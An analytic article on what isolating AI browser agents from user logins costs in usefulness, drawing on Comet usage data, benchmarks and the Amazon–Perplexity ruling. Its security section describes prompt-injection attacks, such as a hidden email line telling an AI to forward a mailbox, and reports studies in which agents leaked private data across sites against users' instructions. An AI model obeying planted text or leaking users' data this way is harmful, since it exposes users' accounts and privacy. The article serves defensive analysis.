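# The usefulness cost of isolating AI agents from user credentials

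## Logins, sessions and what isolation removes

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as opening a page or sending a message, and ordinary software carries them out. Many of the tasks people want to give an agent require accounts, such as a mailbox, a bank account, a shared document or a supplier's billing page. An agent that can enter those accounts can also do damage in them, either through its own error or because someone has tricked it. One response is credential isolation, which means running the agent without any of the user's credentials or sessions. A credential is anything that proves identity to a service, such as a password or a passkey (a cryptographic key that replaces the password). Isolation limits the damage, but it also rules out account-dependent tasks, which the agent cannot finish without access to one of the user's accounts. Brokered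 access is a middle option in which a trusted component or the user lets the agent into an account without giving it the underlying credential.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find last month's phone bill on the provider's website and email it to an accountant. The agent needs access to two accounts. The phone company shows its bills only on web pages built for people, so someone or something has to sign in and click through them. The mailbox also has a programming interface, a set of requests through which other software can read and send mail directly. A link from an agent to such an interface is called a connector. Many services have no connector. *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, an August 2026 announcement from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists internal dashboards, legacy systems and vendor portals among the tools that do not connect to Claude, and offers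 a browser extension as a way to use them. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* gives the example of collecting invoices from several vendor portals for a budget spreadsheet, which repeats the first half of the phone-bill task on each portal.

### What happens at login

HTTP, the protocol that browsers and websites use, handles each request separately. It doesn't link a click on "Bills" to the password the user typed a minute earlier, so websites have to make that link themselves. MDN's *Session management*, a page in a standard reference for web developers, describes the usual method. At login, the server checks who the user is, records the result, generates a session ID and sends a copy to the browser. The browser sends this ID instead of the password with every later request, and the server looks it up to decide what to allow.

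The signed-in state that the service keeps in this way is called a session. Its ID usually travels in a cookie, a short piece of text that the site stores in the browser and the browser sends back automatically. Barth (2011), in *HTTP State Management Mechanism*, a technical standard for cookies, gives the sample value 31d4d96e407aad42. That is 16 characters, or 64 bits, the minimum length for a session secret in NIST's *Session Management*, a guideline from the US standards institute. While the session lasts, the service uses a string like this to tell the account holder's requests from a stranger's. Barth suggests two weeks as a reasonable lifetime for a session ID.

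Software that connects through a programming interface usually uses a token instead. A service issues this string, which lets its holder make requests until it expires or the service revokes it. Users commonly authorise such tokens through the OAuth protocol. A token can remain valid long after the user has left, so NIST forbids services to treat a token alone as a sign that the user is present.

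Hiding the password from an agent is therefore a much weaker measure than withholding the session. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) describes malware that copies session cookies from the browser, which lets an attacker enter the accounts without learning a password. The remedy it presents, now available in Chrome on Windows, ties the session to a key locked in the computer's hardware, so a copied cookie soon stops working anywhere else. This doesn't stop an agent working inside the user's own browser, because the agent can use the session without copying the cookie. MDN makes the same point about malicious scripts. Even if a site makes its cookie unreadable to scripts, a script running in the page can still send requests, the browser will attach the cookie, and the server will grant the user's privileges.

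If the user is already logged in, a browser agent can open the bills, read the mail and send a message in the user's name without ever seeing a password or a cookie. Hiding the password doesn't keep the agent out of an open account, but it does prevent the agent from revealing the password. It also helps on sites that ask for a fresh login before a risky step, such as changing the password.

### Three ways to run a browser agent

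Most browser agents work in the same loop. The software sends the model the user's task and the content of the current page, the model returns an instruction such as a click, and the software performs it. The agent's access depends on where the browser runs and what is already stored in it. In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) distinguish three arrangements.

An agent that runs as an extension in the user's own browser can use the open tabs and live sessions and, with the right permissions, files on the computer. If the user is signed in to the phone company and the mailbox, the agent can complete an errand that needs both in one go. Claude in Chrome works this way, as does an extension for Playwright, a browser-automation tool. According to Playwright's *Browser extension*, that extension reuses the user's logged-in sessions, cookies and installed extensions.

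Alternatively, the agent can start a fresh browser on the user's machine. The agent may still have access to local files, but the browser has none of the user's cookies or saved passwords, so the phone company's site shows a login page. The user can sign in by hand or put a password in the task. According to Playwright's *Profile & State*, the tool's server for AI agents keeps cookies and logins between runs by default, in its own profile. Another setting starts every run without them, though the user can still load saved logins from a file.

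The last arrangement runs the browser on a remote machine, without access to the user's cookies, saved passwords and files. The user may still be able to give the agent access to accounts. Shapira and colleagues note that OpenAI's Operator, an early remote agent, allowed users to enter credentials during a session and could preserve the logged-in state for later sessions. Moving an existing session from a laptop to the remote machine is less dependable, because a site may treat a new device or network address as a sign of theft and end the session. A session bound to the laptop's hardware would not work there at all. In practice, the user has to log in again on the remote machine.

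Once the user signs in to a mailbox in a remote browser, that browser is no longer isolated from the mailbox. A browser with no logins is isolated from every account, even if it runs on the user's own computer and can reach other things. Defaults matter because few people change them. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome*, people who already used the extension keep working in their own signed-in Chrome, while people new to having Claude use a browser get a separate one built into Claude.

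### Why accounts raise the stakes

Prompt injection is text in a page, file or message that an agent wrongly obeys. For example, an attacker might send the user an email with a hidden line telling any AI that reads it to forward the rest of the mailbox to an outside address. A signed-out agent that obeys such a line on a public page can still waste effort, mislead the user or leak whatever the user typed into the task. Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) write in *SPIDES* that injection can leak data and, once the agent has logged in to a site, can also cause consequential actions under the user's account.

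Security researchers call this weakness a confused deputy, after a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file and let its callers name the output file, so a caller could overwrite the billing file by naming it. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, applies the idea to browser agents, where the user's session supplies the authority, the page supplies the target, and nothing checks that the two belong together. Barth described a version of this in 2011, warning that browsers attach cookies to a request no matter who prompted it. Language models make the problem harder to fix. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that such models have no inherent way to tell instructions from data and calls them "inherently confusable". Its advice, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over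 Prompt Injection Attacks*, is to reduce the risk and the impact and not to expect a complete fix.

The risk has fallen. In Anthropic's August 2026 tests without additional safeguards, attacks devised by professional testers succeeded 17.6% of the time against the older Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5. With every safeguard running, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% did against Claude Fable 5. Anthropic was testing its own defences against its own collection of attacks. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted instructions on pages that an agent visited after handling private data elsewhere. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser copied the data onto the page containing the instructions in 99 of 150 runs. Anthropic still tells its users to keep the agent away from banking, health records and anything involving credentials, which amounts to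 asking them to do some of the isolation themselves.

An agent can leak private information between websites even without an attacker. Browsers normally stop a script on one website from reading another, but an agent remembers what it read on one page when it writes on the next. Wang and colleagues asked an agent to summarise a page that had a second, private page embedded in it and to post the summary there. The private content went into the post every time. They saw no leaks when the agent visited the two pages one after the other with no planted instructions, but they counted only exact copies. *AgentTell* (2026) studied what agents reveal through their choices, covering six models and 9,760 sessions. Agents that had read private information on one site revealed it through their actions on another in 61.1% of sessions, although the user had forbidden it and the task did not require it.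 An agent isolated from the user's credentials would have had much less private information to reveal.

Forbidding all movement of data between sites would block legitimate tasks such as the phone-bill task, which consists of moving a document from one site to another. Zverev and colleagues built a test set of 56 harmless tasks, 22 of which need such a transfer. Their defence leaves the agent signed in and controls what untrusted text can influence and where private data can go. It blocked every attack and completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of the harmless tasks, depending on the model. It relies on website operators to label which parts of their pages are trustworthy and which are private, so a user cannot switch it on for a phone company's site until the company adds those labels.

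### Counting what isolation costs

Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, treat an agent's access to sensitive data as a design choice: more of it allows more complex tasks and raises the potential impact of a breach. A short formula captures the usefulness side of that trade. Take all the tasks that the agent could do with full account access. Let *p* be the share of them that are account-dependent, and *r* the share of those account-dependent tasks that brokered access recovers. A restriction leaves the other 1 − *p* untouched and brokered access gives back *pr*, so

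retained usefulness = (1 − *p*) + *pr* = 1 − *p*(1 − *r*)

In a hypothetical case, a user has 50 tasks a month for an agent, and 20 of them need an account, so *p* is 0.4. Full isolation recovers none of those 20, so *r* is 0 and the user keeps 0.6 of the usefulness, or 30 tasks. If brokered access recovers 15 of the 20, *r* is 0.75 and retained usefulness is 1 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.9, or 45 tasks. For a user with *p* at 0.8, full isolation would leave only 0.2, and the same brokered access would raise that to 0.8. Retained usefulness therefore depends heavily on *p*, which researchers can estimate from usage records or benchmark tasks.

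*r* counts only finished tasks. A connector to the mailbox alone does not recover the phone-bill task, because the bill stays behind the phone company's login, and a well-drafted email without the bill attached does not count. Tasks that span several accounts are therefore more likely to fail. If brokered access worked for 80% of accounts, it would recover only 64% of tasks that need two independently chosen accounts.

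The retained share of 0.6 assumes that all tasks are equally valuable and that the agent is equally able with and without a login. If each account-dependent task in the example were worth twice as much as the others, full isolation would retain 30 units of value out of 70, or 0.43. If instead the agent succeeded at 90% of the open tasks and only 60% of the account-dependent ones, perhaps because billing sites are awkward to navigate, it would finish 39 tasks with full access and 27 under isolation, raising the retained share to 0.69. The first correction lowers the share and the second raises it, and either could be large.

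The formula also omits the time and effort that recovery requires from the user. Some brokered access works by handoff, in which the agent pauses to ask the user to sign in or approve a step, then continues. In the phone-bill task, the user might sign in to the phone company, type in a code sent by text message and approve the email. The formula counts that as a full recovery. If the user could have done the errand alone in four minutes and the handoffs took three, the agent saved only one minute. If the user was in a meeting when the request arrived, the task was delayed. Zverev and colleagues take some account of this by comparing how many tasks different defences complete when the user will grant at most eight approvals. Set-up also takes time. Twenty minutes authorising a connector may be worthwhile for a monthly bill, but hardly for a single one.

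These burdens can undo the protection as well as the convenience. NIST prefers sessions to repeated requests for credentials partly because people tire of the requests and look for workarounds. A user who is fed up with handoffs can paste their phone company password into the task, which gives the agent the credential that isolation was meant to keep from it.

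## What Comet users asked a signed-in agent to do

Records from an agent that already has its user's logins offer one way to estimate *p*, the share of tasks that need an account. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025), the first large field study of such an agent, describes who used Comet Assistant and for what. Comet Assistant is built into Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, and can act in accounts the user has open there. Five of the study's six authors worked for Perplexity and the sixth at Harvard. The logs are Perplexity's own, so outsiders cannot check the counts.

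### Which queries the study counted

The data cover desktop use from Comet's launch on 9 July 2025 to 22 October, the day before Perplexity began to roll out a new version of the agent. The study used three samples. The first, used to measure growth in adoption, contained every Comet user in the period, millions of people with hundreds of millions of queries. The second, used to link usage to occupation, contained 100,000 random users. The third contained 100,000 random people who had used the agent at least once, and the study classified all their agentic queries. All the figures on tasks and websites come from this third sample.

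A query was agentic if the agent took control of the browser or acted on an outside application, such as a mail or calendar program, through a connector. Plain web searches did not count. The study's percentages are shares of the tasks in which the agent acted, so the account-dependent share of all Comet queries would probably be lower. Software determined which queries called for the agent. In Perplexity's tests, about 90% of the queries it selected were agentic, and it found about 90% of all agentic queries.

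The sample excludes business and government customers, people who had deleted their accounts or refused to let Perplexity keep their data for training, anyone not logged in to Perplexity, and queries in incognito mode. It is hard to say whether these exclusions raise or lower *p*. Business customers presumably do much of their work inside company accounts, while people who refuse data retention may also be wary of letting an agent into their email.

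The study also excluded the rare queries that triggered more than one call to the browser or a connector. The phone-bill task could have been one of them if the agent fetched the bill in the browser and sent it through a mail connector. The agent also worked in a single web environment at the time, so the data provide little evidence about tasks that span two accounts.

The users were enthusiasts. Perplexity first offered Comet to subscribers paying $200 a month, then to students and subscribers paying $20, and opened it to everyone on 2 October. People who had access before that date were about a third of users but made about two thirds of the agentic queries. When Perplexity surveyed some early users, the typical respondent was a man of 35 or older with a full-time job in technology.

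A classifier gave each query a topic, a subtopic and one or more of 90 tasks. On 1,000 hand-labelled queries, it chose the right topic 89% of the time and the right subtopic 83%. When both were right, it matched the task 81% of the time, so the whole label was correct for roughly two queries in three. Some of the errors arose because the queries were hard to classify. The human annotators disagreed about the main topic and subtopic of 370 of the 1,000, and the research team settled those.

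### Topics and websites

Productivity was the largest topic, with 36% of agentic queries, followed by learning and research (21%), media (16%), shopping (10%), jobs (7%) and travel (7%). Within productivity, people mostly asked the agent to edit documents, manage accounts and deal with email. The most common task overall was help with course exercises, at 9.4% of queries.

In shopping and travel, people used the agent to search much more often than to buy or book. About 72% of queries about goods involved searching for products, 20% involved putting something in a cart, and fewer than 5% involved a purchase. Of the queries about flights and other transport, 93% included a search and under 10% included a booking. An agent without logins could have done most of this work.

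The website is a better guide than the topic to whether a task needs an account, since people can do research on public pages or behind a subscription. Yang and colleagues took the website from the logs, so the classifier's mistakes do not affect it. They list every site or group of sites with more than 1% of queries. The last column below is a judgement about each site and does not come from their study.

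| Website | Share of agentic queries | Work there normally needs the user's account |
|---|---|---|
| Google Docs, Sheets, Slides and Forms | 11.97% | Yes |
| Email services | 11.23% | Yes |
| LinkedIn | 9.42% | Yes |
| YouTube | 7.03% | Partly |
| Amazon | 3.46% | Partly |
| Instagram | 2.56% | Yes |
| Messengers | 2.47% | Yes |
| Google Maps | 2.20% | Partly |
| Coursera (online courses) | 2.04% | Yes |
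| X | 2.00% | Yes |
| GitHub (code hosting) | 1.85% | Partly |
| Facebook | 1.77% | Yes |
| NetAcad (networking courses) | 1.75% | Yes |
| Canva (graphic design) | 1.49% | Yes |
| Canvas (coursework) | 1.44% | Yes |
| Notion (notes and projects) | 1.13% | Yes |

### An estimate of the account-dependent share

The twelve rows marked "Yes" add up to 49.3% of agentic queries. The four sites that are partly usable without signing in add 14.5%. The other 36.2% went to sites too small for the list. Yang and colleagues did not ask which queries needed a login, so the 49.3% figure is an inference from their table. It suggests that *p* is about 0.49, in which case full isolation would leave an agent about half as useful.

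The decimal places in these percentages mean little. Amazon accounts for 3.46% of all queries in the table above but 3.84% for goods alone in the study's breakdown of shopping, which is impossible if both are percentages of the same total.

The 49% is probably too high, because some of the pages on these sites are public and some of the tasks were only searches. About half of the social media queries involved searching for posts or messages, and 54% of the professional networking queries involved searching for profiles. LinkedIn, Instagram, X and Facebook together account for 15.8% of queries. The 49% falls to 41% if public pages would have been enough for half of those queries, and to 34% if they would have been enough for all of them. Nearly all of that 34% is documents, email, messages and coursework.

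The agent may not have needed access to the user's account for every task on a site that requires a login. For example, a student can get the same help with an exercise by pasting it into a chat window. Email sites had 11.2% of queries, but the classifier labelled only 5.7% of queries as email management, so about half of the queries on email sites had some other label. Some of those users may just have had their email open when they typed the request.

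The 49% could also be off in the other direction, because it was calculated as if nothing outside the twelve rows needed an account. Private code on GitHub, past orders on Amazon and a user's own YouTube playlists all need one. So does much of the unlisted 36%, which would include a phone company's billing pages. Account management made up 7.4% of queries, and its five most common sites covered only 28% of those, so most were spread over many small sites. But the label is loose, since one of the study's own examples of account management is a request to group the browser's tabs by topic, which needs no login.

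The subtopics are a rough check because they also cover the small sites. Work that normally happens inside an account makes up 53% of queries: email, calendars, project and account management, courses, social media and messaging, professional networking, and editing documents, spreadsheets and media. Research, shopping, travel, news, sport and video, which mostly do not need an account, make up 29%. The other 18% could go either way and includes programming, games, music, investments and job applications. This puts *p* between about 0.5 and 0.7, before any deduction for public pages. The check agrees with the first estimate, but this is only mildly reassuring because both use the same queries and the check relies on a classifier that gets one subtopic in six wrong.

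A harder problem is that people given a signed-in agent choose tasks that use the logins. Someone whose agent can't open their mail soon stops asking about mail and may ask for more research instead. The 49% measures what these users would lose on the first day of isolation, before they changed their habits. Replacement tasks would recover some of that value, but probably not all of it, since the users preferred the signed-in tasks when they had the choice.

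The logs also omit tasks that people kept from the agent because they did not trust it. Only 0.26% of queries asked for a summary or analysis of banking information, which may reflect caution more than lack of interest. If so, *p* would be higher for a more trustworthy agent. Benchmarks avoid both problems by fixing the tasks in advance, but researchers choose those tasks.

### Other agents since Comet

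No later study repeats the Comet count, but two from 2026 give some evidence on whether the mix of tasks has changed. Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, studied Computer, a general agent that Perplexity released in February 2026. A user gives it a goal, and it works through many steps and returns a finished product. PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* (2026) points out that three of the four authors work for Perplexity and that the study includes no competing product.

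Yang's essay, also titled *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, reports that people used Computer mostly to research and make things. Whether an agent needs a user's account to make a document can depend on the product. Comet users who wanted a document usually had the agent type into Google Docs, where it needed their session, but an agent that builds the file itself can deliver it without entering any account.

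The study's figures on connectors seem to support a lower *p*. Yang found that 7.9% of Computer sessions called at least one connector, compared with 1.8% of sessions with Perplexity's ordinary search product. Computer sessions that used connectors averaged 15 connector calls each.

However, these figures come from 10,000 matched pairs of sessions in which the same user typed almost the same opening request into both products. People are unlikely to ask a search engine to clear their inbox, so the matching probably removed many of the tasks that need an account. An agent can also reach an account without a connector. For both reasons, the 7.9% is not comparable with Comet's 49%.

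The matched sessions are more useful as evidence of how much an agent can do with little access. The authors estimate that a task took 269 minutes when a person used search and did the remaining steps by hand, and 36 minutes with Computer. Since 92% of the sessions called no connector, much of that saving presumably did not depend on one. These times are approximate because the authors had to assume how long a person would need for each step.

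Yang also found that the agent paused to ask for approval in 24.2% of the Computer sessions. Users stopped 3.7% of Computer sessions and 3.4% of search sessions, so the requests for approval did not make these early users noticeably more likely to give up.

The other study, *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), looks at the tools that developers give their agents. Stein collected 177,436 public tools built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. He sorted them into tools that read data, reason about it, or act, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser or a whole computer, grew from 41% to 50%.

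Agents are thus doing more and reading less, but some actions, such as editing a file on the user's own disk or running code, do not require an account. Playwright, one of the popular tools in the data, drives a browser, but downloads do not show whether that browser is signed in. Payment tools are a clearer case because moving money normally requires access to an account or a wallet. Stein found that the number of MCP servers (packages of tools) that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

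His data cover a different population from Comet's. Packages made up mainly of software and IT tools had 90% of the downloads, while programming was under 4% of Comet queries. Downloads also measure what developers install, not what their agents use, and they leave out the ready-made connectors that ordinary users switch on in a chatbot. The Comet figure of about half therefore remains the best available for consumer browser agents, though it dates from 2025. Coding agents' need for credentials has to be considered separately, because much of their work happens in local files.

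### When the website objects

The Comet data describe access as a matter between the user and the agent, but Amazon argues that the site must authorise it too. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar Californian law, both written against hacking, alleging that Comet was entering customers' password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorisation. The customers had given their permission, so the dispute is over whether that is enough when the site has refused.

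According to an article on Mondaq, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) that a site may block a third party even if users have willingly shared their credentials with that party. On 9 March 2026 a district judge relied on that case to bar Perplexity's agents from Amazon. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she found "strong evidence" of a violation, partly because Perplexity had continued after Amazon sent it a cease-and-desist letter. The Ninth Circuit suspended her order during the appeal.

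On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. Comet sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. For that reason, the judges concluded that the assistant is a tool and that the user accesses the site, according to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

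For now, a customer's permission is enough under these two laws for an agent that works as Comet does. The lawsuit continues, because the appeals court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win and sent the case back to the district court. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the court ruled on a new question and on the facts before it. An agent whose browser runs on the provider's machines might fare worse, because the provider's computers do contact the site in that case. The ruling also doesn't require Amazon or a phone company to build pages that an agent can use.

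## What benchmarks show about tasks that need an account

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt. Researchers could measure how much less useful isolation makes an agent by running each task with and without the user's logins. The best-known benchmarks for web agents do not make this comparison, because they either avoid logins or supply them to every agent.

### How well-known tests hide the cost

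Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 live websites, such as finding the economy baggage allowance on Qatar Airways or the cheapest used Honda Civic with certain features. *WebHarbor* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the test's records mark all 300 tasks as requiring no login and include no stored session. The account-dependent share, *p*, is therefore 0, and an agent without credentials should do as well as one signed in to everything. The same is nearly true of WebVoyager, an older test on live websites, where only one of the 643 tasks includes an explicit instruction to sign in with credentials.

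WebArena and REAL include work inside accounts. WebArena consists of working websites that researchers host themselves, including a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. In one task, the agent must find a code change awaiting the user's review, then thank its author if he has replied and remind him if he hasn't. REAL has replicas of 11 commercial websites. Both tests start every agent in a browser that is already signed in, with full access to the account, so the scores don't measure how much worse an agent would do without that access.

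### How four tests chose their tasks

WebHarbor, released in November 2026, includes logging in as part of the task. Over about five months, 57 contributors used coding agents to build replicas of 153 websites, with 3,518 tasks. The websites come from WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, but WebHarbor leaves out Online-Mind2Web's own tasks, which mostly involve looking things up. For the Online-Mind2Web sites, people listed the main functions, a language model expanded the list into possible tasks, and people reviewed the results. One task asks the agent to log in to a copy of Airbnb, compare two cabins on the user's wishlist and book the first.

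GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, classified 1,117 of the tasks, or 31.8%, as requiring authentication. That share is largely a result of the method. Wang, Wu and colleagues instructed the coding agents to write 15 to 20 tasks per site and to cover all its functions, from search to account management, so a heavily used site got about as many tasks as an obscure one. The share also depends on the choice of sites. They came from tests of public pages, so WebHarbor has a copy of Cambridge Dictionary but no mail service or Google document editor, which belong to the two busiest groups of sites in the Comet data. It has a copy of Verizon, a phone company, but each task runs on a single site, so WebHarbor could test only the first half of the phone-bill task.

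*MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) draws its tasks from 2,749 real uses of the personal agent OpenClaw, which its users discussed on the chat service Discord. The researchers dropped near-duplicates, requests that no simulated computer could carry out (such as phoning the user's mother), and requests that needed an application outside the 17 they had built. They rewrote the rest as 184 tasks for one fictional user, Michael Scott from the television series *The Office*. His computer holds 2,398 emails and 1,812 bank transactions, and it is signed in to all 17 applications. In one task, the agent has to check that a colleague is in his chat contacts and then send her a hundred dollars from his bank.

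Jang and colleagues sort these tasks by type but do not count how many need an account. Their definitions suggest that nearly all do, since the tasks involve finding, combining or changing things in the user's own records. The likely exceptions are tasks the agent could finish from files on the computer, such as expense reports and boarding passes. For this test, *p* is therefore close to 1, and full isolation would leave the agent with very little to do.

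That high share does not measure what OpenClaw users want, because the researchers discarded requests that did not fit their 17 applications, which include mail, a calendar, a bank and a tax program. They do not report how many requests each rule removed. OpenClaw users have also chosen to give an agent free access to their computers, so they probably ask for more tasks that need an account than most people would.

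WebBench, from May 2025, is now mostly of historical interest, though its makers picked websites by traffic. Skyvern, which makes a browser agent, and its partner Halluminate began with the world's thousand busiest websites, according to Skyvern's *Web Bench*. They removed repeated domains, sites without an English version and sites behind a paywall, then compiled 5,750 tasks for the remaining 452 sites and published 2,454 of them. According to Steel.dev's *WebBench*, 64.4% of the published tasks involve only reading, while the rest involve creating, changing or deleting something, or handling files.

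The other 35.6% is only a rough guide to *p*, because some information tasks need a login, such as reading a bank balance, and some other tasks don't, such as filling in a contact form. WebHarbor has almost the same proportion of search and information tasks, 64.9%, but the two tests draw on similar kinds of popular website, so the agreement is weak evidence about what users want.

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) has 153 tasks on 144 live websites, including purchases, bookings and job applications. For the test, the researchers asked people which websites they regularly used and what they might want to submit there. Software blocks the final request, so no real order or application goes through. The researchers excluded tasks that only look something up, so the test does not measure how much of people's demand is for such lookups. They also excluded tasks that require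 a government ID or a code sent to a phone, both common obstacles for an agent without the user's help.

Each ClawBench run begins with a fresh browser profile, a new mailbox and a file of personal details. The agent starts with no accounts at the shops or services, so it has to open one if a site requires it. Zhang and colleagues group their tasks by area of life and don't say how many need an account. In their case studies, an agent on a skincare shop's website got as far as entering a delivery address without signing in, but an agent that made a poll on the scheduling site Doodle had to create an account.

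None of the 153 tasks can depend on an account the user already had with the site, because the mailbox is new each time and human testers completed every task in the same environment. In that sense *p* is 0, apart from the mailbox itself. TIGER-Lab, a research group that hosts the benchmark, publishes the task definitions and recordings of the runs, so other researchers could count how many tasks require a new account.

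ClawBench shows that an agent with its own mailbox can do some things without the user's credentials, such as buying from a shop as a new customer. Its own mailbox would not help with the phone-bill task, which needs the user's existing account.

*p* ranges from 0 to nearly 1, depending on the benchmark. Each team decided in advance what kinds of task to include, and none drew a random sample of what people ask agents to do. Usage records remain the better source for *p*, despite their faults. Benchmarks are more useful for finding out why agents fail.

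### Lack of access and other reasons for failure

Zhang and colleagues examined 26 failed runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the eight models they tested, and attributed each failure to one or more causes.

| Cause of failure | Runs out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Blocked by a check against bots | 8 |
| Stopped before the final submission | 7 |
| Stuck at login or sign-up | 5 |
| Chose the wrong product | 4 |
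| Got caught in a loop on a changing page | 3 |
| Invented personal details | 2 |

Trouble with logins was a factor in about a fifth of the failures. The sample is small, and even if it were random, the true share among all 102 of the model's failures could be anywhere from about 9% to 38%. The login category also includes failures that more access might not have prevented. In the example given, the agent entered an email address to log in to the grocery service Instacart but never went on to the checkout.

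ClawBench's scoring hides some access problems. If a site asks for phone verification and the agent has done everything correctly up to that point, the run counts as a success, even though a real user would still have no order.

In MyPCBench, the agent always has the logins it needs, which makes failures with other causes easier to see. The most common faults were declaring a task finished too early and skipping an application the task required. Claude Opus 4.6 fully completed 66% of tasks involving one application, but only 36% of those involving seven or more. Agents therefore fail at much account work even with full access, so isolation prevents only the tasks they could have completed.

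Bot detection is a separate barrier. Many websites try to keep out automated visitors, for example with a captcha, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. In experiments by Wang, Wu and colleagues, bot detection blocked about 38% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks. None of those tasks needs a login, so missing credentials did not cause these failures.

The 38% is specific to their set-up. Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards* lists an agent called Hark that scored 97.7% on Online-Mind2Web in August 2026, as judged by people. Hark could not have scored that high if websites had blocked it as often, unless the judges left out the blocked runs. Wang, Wu and colleagues leave such runs out of the scores they report, which makes their agents look more useful than they would be to someone whose task was blocked. Skyvern also found that the service running the browser affected how many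 sites an agent could reach, though it was comparing its own service with a competitor's and rated its own higher.

A login would not make an agent look human. In the ClawBench recordings, people left about 190 to 270 milliseconds between keystrokes and moved the mouse, while agents left 3 to 16 milliseconds and didn't move it. Websites could detect an agent in the user's own browser by the same signs.

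The two barriers can still overlap. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) describes a benchmark that captures a fresh Google login before every task to avoid bot detection. Skyvern lists bot detection on Google's login page among the common causes of failure. An isolated agent using a fresh browser may therefore fail some tasks on public pages too, if websites are more likely to flag a browser that hasn't visited them before. The 1 − *p* term in the formula for retained usefulness assumes that isolation doesn't affect those tasks.

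Handing over to the user could help with either barrier. Zhang and colleagues describe a run in which GLM-5 had to apply for a flat through Zillow. The site required it to press and hold a button to prove it was human. GLM-5 recognised the check but couldn't pass it, so it moved to a different rental site and submitted nothing. A person could have passed the check in a few seconds. On other sites, the obstacle was a code or email verification at the last step, which the user could also have completed.

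### Scores for newer agents

The scores in the original papers go out of date quickly. Sonnet 4.6 completed 33.3% of ClawBench when the test came out, and 68 of the 153 tasks were not completed by any of the eight models. TIGER-Lab's public leaderboard, *ClawBench*, has since added a second set of 130 tasks on 63 platforms. Jang and colleagues' best result on MyPCBench was 55.4%, from Opus 4.6, but Yutori's *MyPCBench Leaderboard* (2026) listed Opus 4.8 at 62.0% by mid-July. Stanford AIMS Lab's *REAL* lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, at 74.7% on 233 tasks.

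| Test | Access at the start | Score | Agent or model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | No login, none needed | 97.7% | Hark | Yutori |
| WebHarbor | Password given in the task | 86.7% | GPT-6 Astra | *WebHarbor* |
| REAL | Signed in | 74.7% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Stanford AIMS Lab |
| MyPCBench | Signed in to 17 applications | 62.0% | Claude Opus 4.8 | Yutori |
| ClawBench | New mailbox, no other accounts | 33.3% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Zhang and colleagues |

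The WebHarbor figure comes from scripts that check the outcome of 306 test tasks. A language model judging the same agent's runs passed 95.4% of them.

The gap between the top and bottom rows does not measure the effect of lacking an account, because the tests differ in their tasks and in the age of the models. Of the three sets of results from 2026 papers, ClawBench's are the oldest. Set-up also affects scores. GPT-5.5 scored 29.3% on MyPCBench in the June paper and 45.1% on the July leaderboard, with the same limit of 100 turns.

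Newer models would probably do better on MyPCBench. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.4% there. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 65.7% for Sol and 72.6% for its successor, Astra, on OSWorld 2.0, another test of computer use. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on 36 tasks from REAL and 38 on live websites, excluding sites that block automated access. Given the original instructions, GPT-6 Astra met 67.5% of the requirements and Claude Opus 5.5 met 67.8%. Their results don't measure the value of a login, because every agent started each task with the same access.

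These success rates affect the estimate of retained usefulness. Suppose that half of a user's tasks need an account, as the Comet data suggest, and that an agent succeeds at 97.7% of the open tasks and 62.0% of the account-dependent ones, the top scores on Online-Mind2Web and MyPCBench. It would complete about 80% of all tasks with full access and 49% under isolation, so it would retain 0.61 of its usefulness, compared with 0.5 if it succeeded equally often at both kinds of task. This is only an illustration, since the two scores belong to different agents and MyPCBench's tasks are often longer. But it implies that as agents get better at account work, isolation removes a larger share of their usefulness.

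### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have run the same tasks with and without the user's sessions. The closest comparison is by Wang, Wu and colleagues, who ran 226 WebArena tasks in two versions with four small models. The browser was already signed in for one version and signed out for the other, which supplied the login details in the task description.

The models completed 4 to 11 fewer tasks when they had to log in themselves, a fall of 1.8 to 4.9 percentage points. The best model went from 65 tasks to 59. Some of the difference is probably chance, because its results didn't fall on every site. Without the automatic login, it completed 17 tasks on the code-hosting site, up from 14, but only one on the forum, down from seven.

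That experiment measures how hard it is to log in with a password. It doesn't measure isolation, because the agent had the credential in both versions, either as a session or as text, and an isolated agent would have neither.

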